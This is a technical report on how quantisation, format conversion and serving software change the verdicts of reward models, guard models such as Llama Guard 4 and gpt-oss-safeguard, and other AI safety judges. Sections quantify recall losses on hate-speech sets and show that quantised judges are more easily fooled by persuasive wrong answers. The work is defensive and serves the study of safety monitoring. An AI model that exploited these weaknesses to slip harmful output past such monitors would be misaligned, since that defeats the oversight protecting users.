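Such a close balance is unusual. Harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones in every other combination of Skywork model and method. For example, INT4 round-to-nearest caused 258 harmful and 110 helpful flips in the smallest model, lowering its accuracy by about 5 points. Incorrect verdicts were still about three times as likely to flip as correct ones, but there were seven times as many correct verdicts. Accuracy therefore usually falls when quantisation changes a small judge's verdicts, but by less than the share of verdicts that changed.

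The paper is a preprint. Its authors disclose that Claude drafted the text and wrote the analysis code under their supervision, and they say they ran the experiments and verified the numbers themselves. The flip counts in the main table match its percentages and accuracy changes.

### Chat models as judges

The same paper tested three general chat models as judges. Each model saw a request with two replies and answered "A" or "B" to pick the better one. The margin was the difference between the logits of "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the replies because chat models often favour one position.

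| Judge | BF16 accuracy | NF4 flips | INT4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | 17.0% | 37.6% |

The 1.1–12.3% range of flip rates in the paper's abstract covers only the reward models. The chat models flipped more often on the same pairs, and even Qwen2.5-7B was less stable than a reward model with 1.7 billion weights. Training a model specifically to judge may therefore improve stability more than making it larger. Guard models are also trained this way, so they may be closer to the reward models than to the chat models, but three chat models are too few to be confident.

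Accuracy was again a poor guide to how many verdicts changed. INT4 rounding changed 190 of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points because 94 verdicts went from right to wrong and 96 went from wrong to right.

### Do flips make a judge easier to fool?

A changed verdict matters little if the judge was only guessing. One test of whether quantised judges are easier to mislead uses 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another language model wrote to be persuasive. A judge counts as fooled if it gives a wrong solution the highest score.

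The smallest Skywork model was fooled on 5.9% of the problems in BF16 and 10.5% after INT4 round-to-nearest quantisation. With GPTQ, the rate rose only to 7.0%. Across the four models with fewer than 4 billion weights, round-to-nearest caused 146 harmful and 54 helpful flips. The model with 8 billion weights had 10 harmful and 7 helpful flips, a difference that could easily be chance.

Whether quantisation made verdicts better or worse depended on the judge as well as the method. Rounding to 4-bit NF4 caused 73 harmful and 35 helpful flips in the four smaller Skywork models, but 13 harmful and 41 helpful flips in the GRM models, so on balance it improved the GRM models' verdicts. The chat models also differed. NF4 raised the share of comparisons in which Qwen2.5-7B preferred a wrong solution from 4.9% to 5.9%, but lowered it from 10.7% to 9.0% for Mistral-7B.

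None of the judges was significantly easier to fool at 4 bits than at BF16 once a larger model wrote the wrong solutions and the researchers kept only the most convincing ones. The paper's explanation is that these solutions already fooled the BF16 judges. Quantisation has the most effect on moderately deceptive items, which the BF16 judge gets right by a narrow margin.

### Llama Guard 4 at 4 and 8 bits

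For guard models, the best evidence comes from the descriptions published with model weights. Red Hat AI converted Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 to 4-bit integers with GPTQ, then tested the original and the 4-bit version on 39 test sets, using the same version of vLLM for both. Average F1 fell from 0.671 to 0.665, and average recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags, from 0.571 to 0.563.

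Red Hat AI also published an 8-bit version that quantises both weights and activations. Its average F1 on the same test sets was 0.669 and its average recall was 0.568. The table shows the six test sets on which the 4-bit version lost the most recall.

| Test set | Original recall | 8-bit recall | 4-bit recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.370 |
| I-CoNa | 0.719 | 0.708 | 0.685 |
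| DynaHate | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| HarmfulQA | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.913 |
| HateCheck | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.649 |
| Average of all 39 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.563 |

Four of the six test sets concern hate speech or stereotypes. Recall also fell by at least 1.5 points on two other hate speech sets, Hatemoji Check and ToxiGen, so the pattern doesn't depend on one unusual set. On most of these sets, the 8-bit version lost little or no recall. An operator who uses Llama Guard 4 mainly to catch hateful content would therefore lose more recall from 4-bit rounding than the average suggests.

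These figures give only a minimum flip rate, which comes from the change in recall. When recall falls from 0.419 to 0.370, at least 4.9% of the harmful items must have flipped, and more if some flips went the other way. Ignoring direction, the average change in recall over the 39 test sets is 1.3 points at 4 bits and 0.7 points at 8 bits, so on average at least 1.3% and 0.7% of the harmful items in a set flipped. The true rates could be several times higher, as with Llama-3.2-1B. Some of the flips may also have nothing to do with precision, because Red Hat AI doesn't report how many verdicts change between two runs of the original model.

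F1 can hide flips even when they all go in the same direction. On the Toxic Chat set, the 4-bit guard and the original both have an F1 of 0.433, although the 4-bit guard's recall is lower (0.508, down from 0.519). For F1 to stay the same, precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) must have risen, from about 0.371 to 0.377. The 4-bit guard therefore missed more harmful items but raised fewer false alarms.

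The averages are also a poor measure of false alarms. On more than half of the 39 test sets, the F1 matches the formula's value for a guard that never flags a harmless item. Those sets probably contain only harmful items, so their F1 would not fall if a quantised guard flagged many more harmless messages.

### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

In 2024, Meta released a 4-bit guard model for phones that matched or beat its larger 16-bit counterpart on some measures. Fedorov and colleagues report an English F1 of 0.904 for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 and 0.899 for Llama Guard 3-1B. The 4-bit model also flagged slightly fewer of the harmless English items, 8.4% compared with 9.0%.

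This result doesn't isolate the effect of precision because the two models differ in several other ways. Meta removed 4 of the 16 layers, narrowed the rest, and cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 that the guard needs. It then trained the model with the rounding included and taught it to imitate a larger Llama Guard. Imitating the larger model raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary training, which is more than the difference in English F1 between the two models.

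Results in other languages were more mixed. The paper says the 4-bit model matched or exceeded the F1 of Llama Guard 3-1B in five of eight languages, but its table shows this for only four, with German slightly lower. The 4-bit model's false alarm rate was higher in six languages and unchanged in the other two. In French it rose from 1.2% to 7.2%, so the two models must have given different verdicts on at least 6% of the harmless French items.

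Retraining with rounding can also change a model's decisions while preserving its accuracy. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) tested this on a small image classifier that was right about 70% of the time. Choosing the fewest bits that kept accuracy acceptable gave a 4-bit model, and 16.7% of its decisions differed from the original's. An image classifier is very different from a guard model, but the result is a reason to compare verdicts item by item after any retraining.

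Such comparisons seem to be missing for other well-known guard models, including Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Studies that mention both a guard model and quantisation often quantise something other than the guard. For example, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used WildGuard to label the replies of chat models that stored their intermediate results at low precision, but did not change WildGuard.

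### How much safer is 8-bit?

*The Vulnerability Window* tested only 4-bit methods, so the best comparison of bit widths comes from the chat models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. The table shows the share of MMLU answers that flipped between right and wrong.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Yi 6B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
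| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 8.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit weights and activations | 4.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 13.6% | 8.7% | 3.7% | not reported | not reported |

With GPTQ, flips were about 7 to 16 times as common with 4-bit weights as with 8-bit weights. Quantising the activations as well removed much of the advantage of 8 bits. SmoothQuant, which makes activations easier to round by making weights somewhat harder to round, flipped more of Llama 2 7B's answers at 8 bits than GPTQ did at 4 bits. 8-bit quantisation is therefore reassuring only if it applies to the weights alone, or if someone has tested the particular method.

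Like the larger reward models, the larger Llama 2 and Yi models generally flipped less than the smaller ones. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger models in their tests of social bias.

Newer methods quantise activations with less loss of accuracy. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 chat models with 8 to 405 billion weights in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025). They describe FP8 for weights and activations as essentially lossless and report accuracy losses of 1–3% per task for well-tuned INT8. They did not count flips, so some changes could have cancelled out in these scores too.

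On a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, the 8-billion-weight model's replies scored 0.66 against its BF16 replies when it ran in FP8, 0.63 in INT8 and 0.58 with 4-bit weights. The wording can therefore differ substantially even when a format barely affects accuracy, which matters if a judge writes out its reasoning.

Red Hat AI has also published an FP8 version of Llama Guard 4. On AART, a set of harmful prompts, its recall was 0.775, compared with 0.776 for the original, 0.769 for the 8-bit integer version and 0.761 for the 4-bit version. This order matches the ranking for chat models, but one test set is not enough to establish it for guards.

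### Graded scores and choices among many replies

Quantisation has more ways to change a score from 1 to 5 than a "safe" or "unsafe" label, because the scale has four boundaries instead of one and an item near any of them can change score. How often quantisation changes a safety judge's graded scores is unknown, because the work on judges has measured choices between two options.

The closest evidence comes from best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N replies to a request and a judge picks the one it scores highest. *The Vulnerability Window* gave the BF16 and NF4 builds of Llama-3.2-1B the same 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. The two builds disagreed on only 4% of RewardBench pairs, but they chose different solutions to 50.3% of the problems. With 64 candidates, several usually score close to the highest, so a small error can change which one is chosen.

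Some of these changes are only the result of ties for the top score. BF16 scores are so coarse that the 64 solutions to a problem typically had only 32 to 39 different scores. Excluding cases where a build's top score was tied, the top-scoring solution differed between the builds for 34.5% of the problems.

Most of the changes did not affect the final answer, which differed on only 4.5% of the problems. Across six combinations of reward model and method, the builds chose different solutions, again without ties, to 14.6–65.7% of the problems but different answers to only 2.6–9.6%. Similarly, two builds of a guard model that writes category codes might both label a message unsafe but assign it to different categories, so the flip rate would depend on whether the operator compares the full output or only the safe/unsafe label.

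Pairwise comparisons may also underestimate the risk for judges that use a fixed threshold. Suppose a reward model gives two replies scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and quantisation lowers both by 0.6. The first reply still wins, so a pairwise test records no flip. But if an operator instead blocks every reply that scores below 1.8, the first reply passes before quantisation and is blocked afterwards.

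## Does converting a low-precision judge back to 16 bits change its verdicts?

Converting a 4-bit judge to 16 bits should change few of its verdicts, and with some formats the weights keep exactly the same values. The conversion does not restore the verdicts of the original 16-bit judge, because the rounding errors stay in the weights. Nobody appears to have counted the changed verdicts for a safety judge, so this answer is based on arithmetic and on tests of other models.

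Operators convert judges in three situations, and each needs a different reference build.

| Conversion | Natural reference build | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original to 4 bits, then back to 16 | the 16-bit original | the rounding error of the 4-bit copy remains |
| 4-bit release to 16 bits | the 4-bit release | none for MXFP4, slight rounding for some formats |
| 4-bit release to 16 bits, then to another 4-bit format | the 4-bit release | usually a second rounding error |

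### Expanding a quantised copy

When only a judge's weights are quantised, for example to 4 bits, a kernel (a multiplication routine written for a particular type of chip) usually converts them back to 16 bits each time the judge runs, then multiplies them by 16-bit activations. Converting the whole file in advance does the same conversion earlier, so the products stay nearly the same, although the file becomes almost four times larger.

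The expanded judge therefore has the same flips as the quantised one. For example, expanding the NF4 copy of the reward model Llama-3.2-1B to BF16 should preserve nearly all of its 119 flips.

A BF16 file may therefore contain weights that were once rounded to 4 bits. Counting the distinct values can reveal this, because a block of 32 weights expanded from MXFP4 contains at most 15, while a block that was never quantised usually contains more.

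### Which weights of gpt-oss-safeguard have 4 bits

The reasoning judge gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with about 21 billion and 117 billion weights. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes both as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, a pair of general reasoning models, but does not mention a number format. Information about the format comes from the documents on gpt-oss.

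Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts. Each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. OpenAI post-trained the models with the expert weights in MXFP4, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). All other weights, including those in the attention layers, use BF16, according to vLLM's *vLLM Now Supports gpt-oss* (2025).

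The file sizes agree with this. According to the model card, the expert layers hold 19.12 billion of the smaller model's 20.91 billion weights and 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion. If those weights are stored at 4.25 bits each and the rest at 16, the files should take up 12.8 and 60.7 GiB. The model card lists 12.8 and 60.8 GiB.

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says that the company released the model's expert weights "exclusively in MXFP4 format", a 4-bit format. A copy of OpenAI's README on a server run by OnethingAI says that OpenAI also ran all its gpt-oss evaluations in MXFP4. Any BF16 version is therefore a conversion that a user or a backend has made from the 4-bit release.

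There is strong but indirect evidence that gpt-oss-safeguard is released in a low-precision format. According to OpenAI's model page on Hugging Face, the larger version fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, but its 117 billion weights would take 234 gigabytes at 16 bits. It is unclear whether OpenAI included the rounding when it fine-tuned the safeguard models, or trained them in a wider format and rounded the weights afterwards.

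### How backends load the 4-bit weights

According to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), the Transformers library unpacks gpt-oss's 4-bit weights to BF16 if the GPU or the installed libraries don't support MXFP4. The smaller gpt-oss model then needs about 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. Hugging Face's documentation lists the requirements for keeping the weights in 4 bits, which include a recent enough NVIDIA GPU, version 3.4 of the Triton library, and two other packages. A single missing package triggers the conversion to BF16, so two servers with the same GPU, weight file and command can run the model at different precisions.

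vLLM recognises MXFP4 from the model's configuration file and normally keeps the expert weights packed. On Intel's Gaudi chips, however, vLLM's code bypasses the MXFP4 setting and loads the weights into a BF16 layout. Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss* says that Ollama runs MXFP4 directly, with no further quantisation or conversion, and Hugging Face says the same of llama.cpp.

Precision labels can be confusing, as one real deployment shows. In early 2026, engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard as a possible filter for spam and abuse. Wikimedia's *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* records that they ran it on an AMD Instinct MI210 with a customised vLLM 0.14 and set the data type to BF16. According to their log, the model used 14.3 GiB "in BF16", and vLLM had automatically detected MXFP4. A script for a later chart labels the same model "unquantized".

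The memory figure is too low for 16-bit weights, which alone would take about 39 GiB, so vLLM must have kept the expert weights packed in 4 bits, and "BF16" must refer to the activations and the remaining layers. AMD names the MI350X and MI355X as chips that multiply MXFP4 numbers directly. The MI210 is older, so the kernel presumably expanded each weight to BF16 just before using it.

Requests of about 200 tokens took about a second. In one test, the judge took 1.8 seconds to reason through the policy and label a request for the chemicals used to make cocaine "Violating". Wikimedia later moved the judge to an experimental part of its own serving platform. The engineers measured speed but did not compare the judge's verdicts with those of another build.

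### Counting the bits

Whether a conversion to BF16 is exact depends on how many significand bits the expanded weight needs. Multiplying a number with p significand bits by one with q gives a product with at most p + q. Multiplying by a power of two adds no significand bits, because it changes only the exponent.

An MXFP4 element has two significand bits, counting the leading 1. In binary, 1.5 is 1.1, 3 is 11 and 6 is 110, all of which are 1.1 times a power of two. The shared scale is also a power of two, so the product still has two significand bits, and BF16 has eight. In the earlier example, multiplying the element 6 by the scale 0.125 gives 0.75, which BF16 stores exactly.

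| Stored format | Bits in the element | Bits in the scale | Bits the product may need | Always fits BF16's 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 2 | none, a power of two | 2 | yes, within BF16's range |
| INT4, BF16 scale | 3 | 8 | 11 | no |
| INT4, FP16 scale | 3 | 11 | 14 | no |
| NVFP4 | 2 | 4 for the block, 24 for the matrix | 30 | no |

INT4 weights may therefore need rounding when converted to BF16. The earlier INT4 example had a scale of 0.1, which BF16 stores as 0.10010. Multiplying by 7 gives 0.70068, and the nearest BF16 value is 0.69922, a change of about 0.2%. A kernel that applies the scale in FP32 keeps 0.70068, so it uses a slightly different weight from a judge converted to BF16 in advance. The difference is small compared with the original 4-bit rounding but enough to flip a near tie.

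For MXFP4, the exceptions are at the extremes of the range. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a scale byte e stands for 2^(e − 127), so the largest product is 6 × 2^127, which is too big for BF16. The smallest, 2^−128, fits, but some chips treat numbers that small as zero. The MX standard also reserves the byte 255 for "not a number", which the usual conversion code turns into infinity, but NVIDIA notes that real weight files do not use it. Trained weights are far from both extremes. FP16 has a narrower range, so weights smaller than about 0.00000003 in magnitude become zero.

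Even when the format allows an exact conversion, the converter must correctly unpack two elements from each byte, match every block with its scale, and put the matrix the right way round. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 120B* lists the company's import of the model from MXFP4 to BF16 for its training software as unverified.

### Why equal weights can still give different logits

Two builds with identical weights can still add their products in different orders, because a kernel for packed 4-bit weights divides the work differently from an ordinary BF16 kernel. If both builds use BF16 activations, they differ only in the order of addition and in where they round.

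Converting a judge to 16 bits may also change the precision of its activations. vLLM's documentation lists six kernels for MXFP4 weights. Two of them, for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, use activations in MXFP8, an 8-bit format with shared scales. Rounding to MXFP8 with E4M3 elements can change an activation by about 6%, compared with 0.4% for BF16. If a judge switches from one of these two kernels to weights expanded to BF16, its weight values stay the same but its activations become more precise. This added precision probably matters more than the order of addition.

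vLLM picks the kernel itself. In one earlier version of vLLM, the code chose a kernel called Marlin if the NVIDIA GPU was older than the Hopper generation, if Triton's kernels were missing, or if PyTorch was older than version 2.8. Upgrading PyTorch could therefore change a judge's logits even though its weight file stayed the same.

Mixture-of-experts models can magnify small numerical differences. If the router selects the four highest-scoring experts and the fourth and fifth have nearly the same score, a rounding difference can swap them, and the layer then uses a different expert's weights.

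No published test appears to run either gpt-oss or gpt-oss-safeguard on the same items in both MXFP4 and expanded BF16. OpenAI suggests checking a new implementation with a set of tool-calling tests and three benchmarks in mathematics, science and health. It considers the implementation probably correct if the aggregate scores are similar to its own. Such scores would reveal a broken converter, but they can hide changes to individual answers, because answers that change from right to wrong offset those that change from wrong to right.

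The nearest available figure comes from the decision model Laya, which changed 0.2% to 2.2% of its decisions when Khan and Tiwari switched it from FP32 to BF16. That switch rounds the weights, but expanding MXFP4 to 16 bits doesn't, so a judge that answers in one pass would probably change fewer verdicts. The figure can't be used to estimate the rate for a reasoning judge, because the outputs of the original and converted versions can diverge at any token.

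If someone does run the test, OpenAI's multi-policy evaluation would be a good place to look for flipped verdicts, because each item has several labels that could change and judges flip more often on items they get wrong. The evaluation gives the judge several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the label is right for every policy. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard got 43.6% of items right, and the model it came from got 32.1%.

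### Is the widest format the correct one?

A test of a general language model shows the problem with treating the 16-bit build as correct and measuring other builds by their distance from it. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) examined whether models that forecast from historical economic data use their memory of what happened next. Given one month's data, Qwen3.6-27B wrote eight forecasts. Jia measured how much more often its forecasts were pessimistic for crisis months, such as those in late 2008, than for calm ones. The effect of the date is this gap when the prompt includes the date minus the gap when the prompt hides it.

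| Build of Qwen3.6-27B | Effect of the date, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 (reference) | 19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| INT4 weights, AWQ method | 17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| BF16 | 5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

Jia decided in advance to call two builds consistent if each one's estimate fell inside the other's interval. The 4-bit build met this criterion, but the BF16 build did not, even after a second full run.

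The evidence for a real difference is weak. The gap between FP8 and BF16 is about 2.3 standard errors if the two builds' errors are independent, which would be fairly convincing for a single comparison. But Jia compared two builds on three measures, and the BF16 build agreed with the reference on the other two. The whole discrepancy came from the prompts that hid the date, where the two BF16 runs also differed widely from each other. Jia calls the result boundary evidence and makes no claim about the mechanism.

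Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that BF16 was wrong. FP8 was the reference because Jia had used it for the main results, not because anyone had shown it to be more accurate. The FP8 and 4-bit builds might share a distortion that BF16 lacks. The result does suggest that builds with fewer bits are not always further from the reference, so an operator who moves to BF16 as a precaution could end up further from the build they validated.

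For a safety judge, the sensible reference is the build used to measure its accuracy or set its threshold. For Llama Guard 4, that would normally be Meta's 16-bit release. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it is probably the MXFP4 release, since a BF16 copy has the same weights and OpenAI seems to have tested the 4-bit form. An operator who tuned a threshold on an FP8 build should compare new builds with that one. Which of two builds is more accurate is a separate question that requires human labels to answer.

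### Quantising a 4-bit release again

Quantising an expanded release to a different format rounds its weights a second time. The table shows how two such sequences of rounding affect the four weights from the earlier examples.

| Route | 0.70 | −0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, then BF16 | 0.75 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| MXFP4, then BF16, then INT4 | 0.75 | −0.429 | 0.107 | 0 |
| NVFP4, then MXFP4 | 0.75 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

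Direct conversion to INT4 turned −0.33 into −0.3, an error of 9%. Going through MXFP4 first gives −0.429, an error of 30%, because both steps round it away from zero. On the last route, 0.03 doubles, whereas direct conversion to MXFP4 made it zero. Two rounding errors can also cancel, but on average the second increases the total error.

NVIDIA and others release models in NVFP4, but AMD's MI350X and MI355X GPUs can't multiply numbers in that format directly, so AMD converts these models to MXFP4. AMD, which sells the hardware, reports no meaningful loss of accuracy compared with software that emulates NVFP4, but it doesn't report how many answers changed. There is some reason to expect changes, since Egiazarian and colleagues showed that NVFP4 preserves the largest value in each block much more precisely than MXFP4 does. In the example, converting to MXFP4 changed the largest weight from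 0.703 to 0.75.

Converting expanded MXFP4 weights back to MXFP4 preserves their values if nobody has changed them in between. Under the usual recipe, a block whose largest element is 4 or 6 gets its old scale back. If the largest element is 2 or 3, the scale halves and every element doubles, and the format can represent all the doubled values. Blocks whose largest element is smaller still work the same way, with larger changes of scale.

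This no longer holds if the model is fine-tuned between the two conversions. In LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), developers expanded gpt-oss-20b to BF16, trained it further, and converted it back to MXFP4. They tested it as a chat model on reasoning in languages other than English and on FalseReject, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that it might needlessly refuse.

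| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Multilingual pass rate | FalseReject pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original release, MXFP4 | 16% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, BF16 | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to MXFP4 | 89% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the rounding included, MXFP4 | 100% | 97% |

Plain rounding removed 39 of the 68 points that fine-tuning had added on FalseReject. This is probably because fine-tuning moves many weights by less than half a step of the 4-bit format, so rounding returns them to where they started. Merging a fine-tuned adapter into BF16 weights can lose small changes in the same way, though BF16's steps are much finer.

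An operator who fine-tunes gpt-oss-safeguard on their own policy would go through the same steps. If they tested the BF16 version but deployed the rounded one, the deployed judge could have lost much of what it learned in fine-tuning. For gpt-oss, NVIDIA recommends fine-tuning in high precision first and then training briefly with the rounding included. Skipping the first stage gave lower accuracy.

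### One recipe, several files

Quantising the same weights with the same recipe on different machines may not produce the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp and Ollama use. They quantised one 16-bit file of the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the same release of llama.cpp on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different type of processor. The two machines produced different files for three of the four quantisation formats tested, although each machine reproduced its own files exactly in ten repeated runs.

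The cause is a difference in rounding. Some processors can compute a × b + c in one operation and round only the final result, while others round the product first. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the processor rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it doesn't. In these formats, the quantiser searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, the rounding difference can change which one it picks, and a different scale can change the 4-bit codes in that block. Turning off the combined operation with one compiler option made the two machines' results identical in all four formats.

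The effect on a judge is probably slight, though Liu and Tsai didn't test verdicts or any safety judge. About 0.1% of the bytes that hold scales and about 0.03% of those that hold 4-bit codes differed. Switching off the shortcut changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by 0.06%, within the measurement error.

Files with the same format name can have larger differences. "Q4_K_M" is a popular 4-bit recipe that gives some matrices more bits than others, and publishers adjust it without saying so. For three Qwen3.5 models, the published Q4_K_M files used different formats from the standard recipe in 75 to 100 weight arrays. Many publishers also run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this measurement for one model with the publisher's own text. Their results typically differed from the publisher's by about 0.005%,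 yet using them changed 141 of the file's 335 arrays.

Operators can rarely reconstruct these choices afterwards. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular GGUF repositories in August 2026. None recorded the processor and compiler settings used to make its files, for which GGUF has no standard field, and only 19 listed the llama.cpp release. Two teams that each convert the same guard model to "Q4_K_M" may therefore be running slightly different judges. The only simple way to rule that out is for both teams to use the same converted file.

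## What changes when the same judge runs on different serving software?

Moving a judge to different serving software can change the tokens it receives, the rule that picks its output tokens, and the arithmetic. In tests of general language models, hidden settings that altered the prompt or the choice of output tokens caused the largest differences, and arithmetic usually mattered less. No published comparison of serving software appears to include a dedicated safety judge, so the size of the effect on judges is unknown.

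### The same weights on six backends

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five language models on five serving programs (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy) and compared each program with Hugging Face's Transformers library. All weights were in FP16, and a single H100 GPU processed one request at a time under greedy decoding. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that the serving programs wouldn't need to. None of the models was a dedicated safety judge. Three were ordinary chat models, and the other two, the DeepSeek model and Qwen3 Thinking, were reasoning models.

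The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of maths problems, and how much scores varied across all six backends. It also shows the variation on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | GSM8K, Transformers | GSM8K, Ollama | GSM8K, highest minus lowest | GPQA, highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.8% | 0.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% | 10.2 points | 3.5 points |
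| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.1 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | 16.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.4 points | 3.5 points |

The 16.6-point gap is the largest in the table, and it grew to 17.2 points in a repeat test on another type of GPU. In the original run, the DeepSeek model answered 27.37% of the GSM8K questions (more than 360 of 1,319) differently under Ollama than under Transformers. As with quantisation, the change in accuracy understates how many answers changed.

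Most of the large GSM8K differences involve Ollama. Excluding Ollama and LMDeploy's result for the DeepSeek model, each model's scores differ by at most 0.7 points across backends. The GPQA scores vary more, partly because each of the test's 198 questions is worth half a point. Most scores were identical across twelve random seeds, so the differences are mainly stable properties of the backends.

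Pape and colleagues also tested two of the models on JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial requests get a harmful reply. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between backends, while Llama 3.1 8B was robust on all of them. The test varied the backend of the model being judged, not the judge's, so the result is a reason to record which backend produced the replies in a safety test.

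Readers often can't tell which backend a study used. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent conference papers that ran open models locally but released no code, and only 36% of them named the backend.

### An extra start token and a repetition penalty

Two hidden defaults explain most of the largest gaps. Ollama added a start token, which marks the beginning of a text, even though the researchers had supplied a finished prompt and asked for no further formatting. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after correcting each default separately.

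| Model and backend | Original | Start token removed | Penalty removed | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% (+7.35) | 73.54% (+11.67) | 78.47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama | 74.30% | 82.64% (+8.34) | 75.97% (+1.67) | 84.23% |
| DeepSeek on LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% (+4.70) | does not apply | 78.47% |

For Llama, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the gap to Transformers. For DeepSeek on Ollama they add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap of 16.6, so the two defaults probably cause some of the same errors. On GPQA, most of the corrections had smaller effects. Removing the start token on Ollama raised Llama's score by 4.55 points and DeepSeek's by 2.02, and removing the penalty raised DeepSeek's by 1.52. Only the penalty's effect on Llama was slightly larger on GPQA, at 2.02 points. Neither default affected accuracy on either test for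 Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use a start token.

An extra start token could affect guard models too. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in *Unread or Unenforced?*, they stopped the tokeniser from adding special tokens because both models' templates already include them. If a backend adds another start token, the prompt begins differently from the guard's training examples. Nobody appears to have measured how many verdicts this changes.

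The repetition penalty can move a logit much further than rounding does. The usual version divides a positive logit by the penalty if the token has already appeared. Suppose a guard gives "safe" a logit of 20.0 and "unsafe" a logit of 19.5, and the penalty is 1.1. If the backend penalises only "safe", its logit falls to 18.2 and the verdict flips. If it penalises both labels, the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45 and the verdict stays the same. Llama Guard's instructions contain both words, so the result depends on whether the backend applies the penalty to tokens in the prompt and how many previous tokens it covers.

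The repetition penalty can also change a reasoning judge's argument, because the judge has to repeat words from the policy to apply it, and the penalty makes each repetition less likely. The DeepSeek model lost 11.67 points on maths problems that it solved by writing out its reasoning, which also requires repeating numbers and words.

### Defaults that apply when the operator sets nothing

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small chat models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on five software setups and recorded each setup's default settings.

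| Backend | Temperature | Repetition penalty | Maximum new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.6 to 1.0, depending on the model | 1.0 or 1.1, depending on the model | 20 |
| vLLM 0.8.5, Python interface | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Ollama 0.31.1 | 0.8 or 1.0, depending on the model | 1.1 | no limit |

None of these defaults is greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, a guard that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.88 will answer "safe" on about 12% of calls, even if nothing else changes. Masoudian and colleagues estimated that about 39% of the variation between backends under default settings remained when they used greedy decoding. They attributed the rest to random sampling and the different defaults, but warned that these effects may interact.

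Part of the remaining 39% may still be due to a hidden default. Under greedy decoding, vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly on the Llama and Gemma models but differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper attributes this to vLLM's kernels. A simpler explanation is the repetition penalty, which Qwen's configuration file sets to 1.1 in Transformers, while vLLM uses 1.0. Both backends use 1.0 for Llama and Gemma. The settings listed for the greedy runs don't include the penalty, so it probably differed only for Qwen.

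Another of their results supports this explanation. When they set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, Qwen's average difference from Transformers on factual tests fell from 0.017 to 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. This evidence is limited because those runs used random sampling and the average covers four setups.

### Differences in arithmetic

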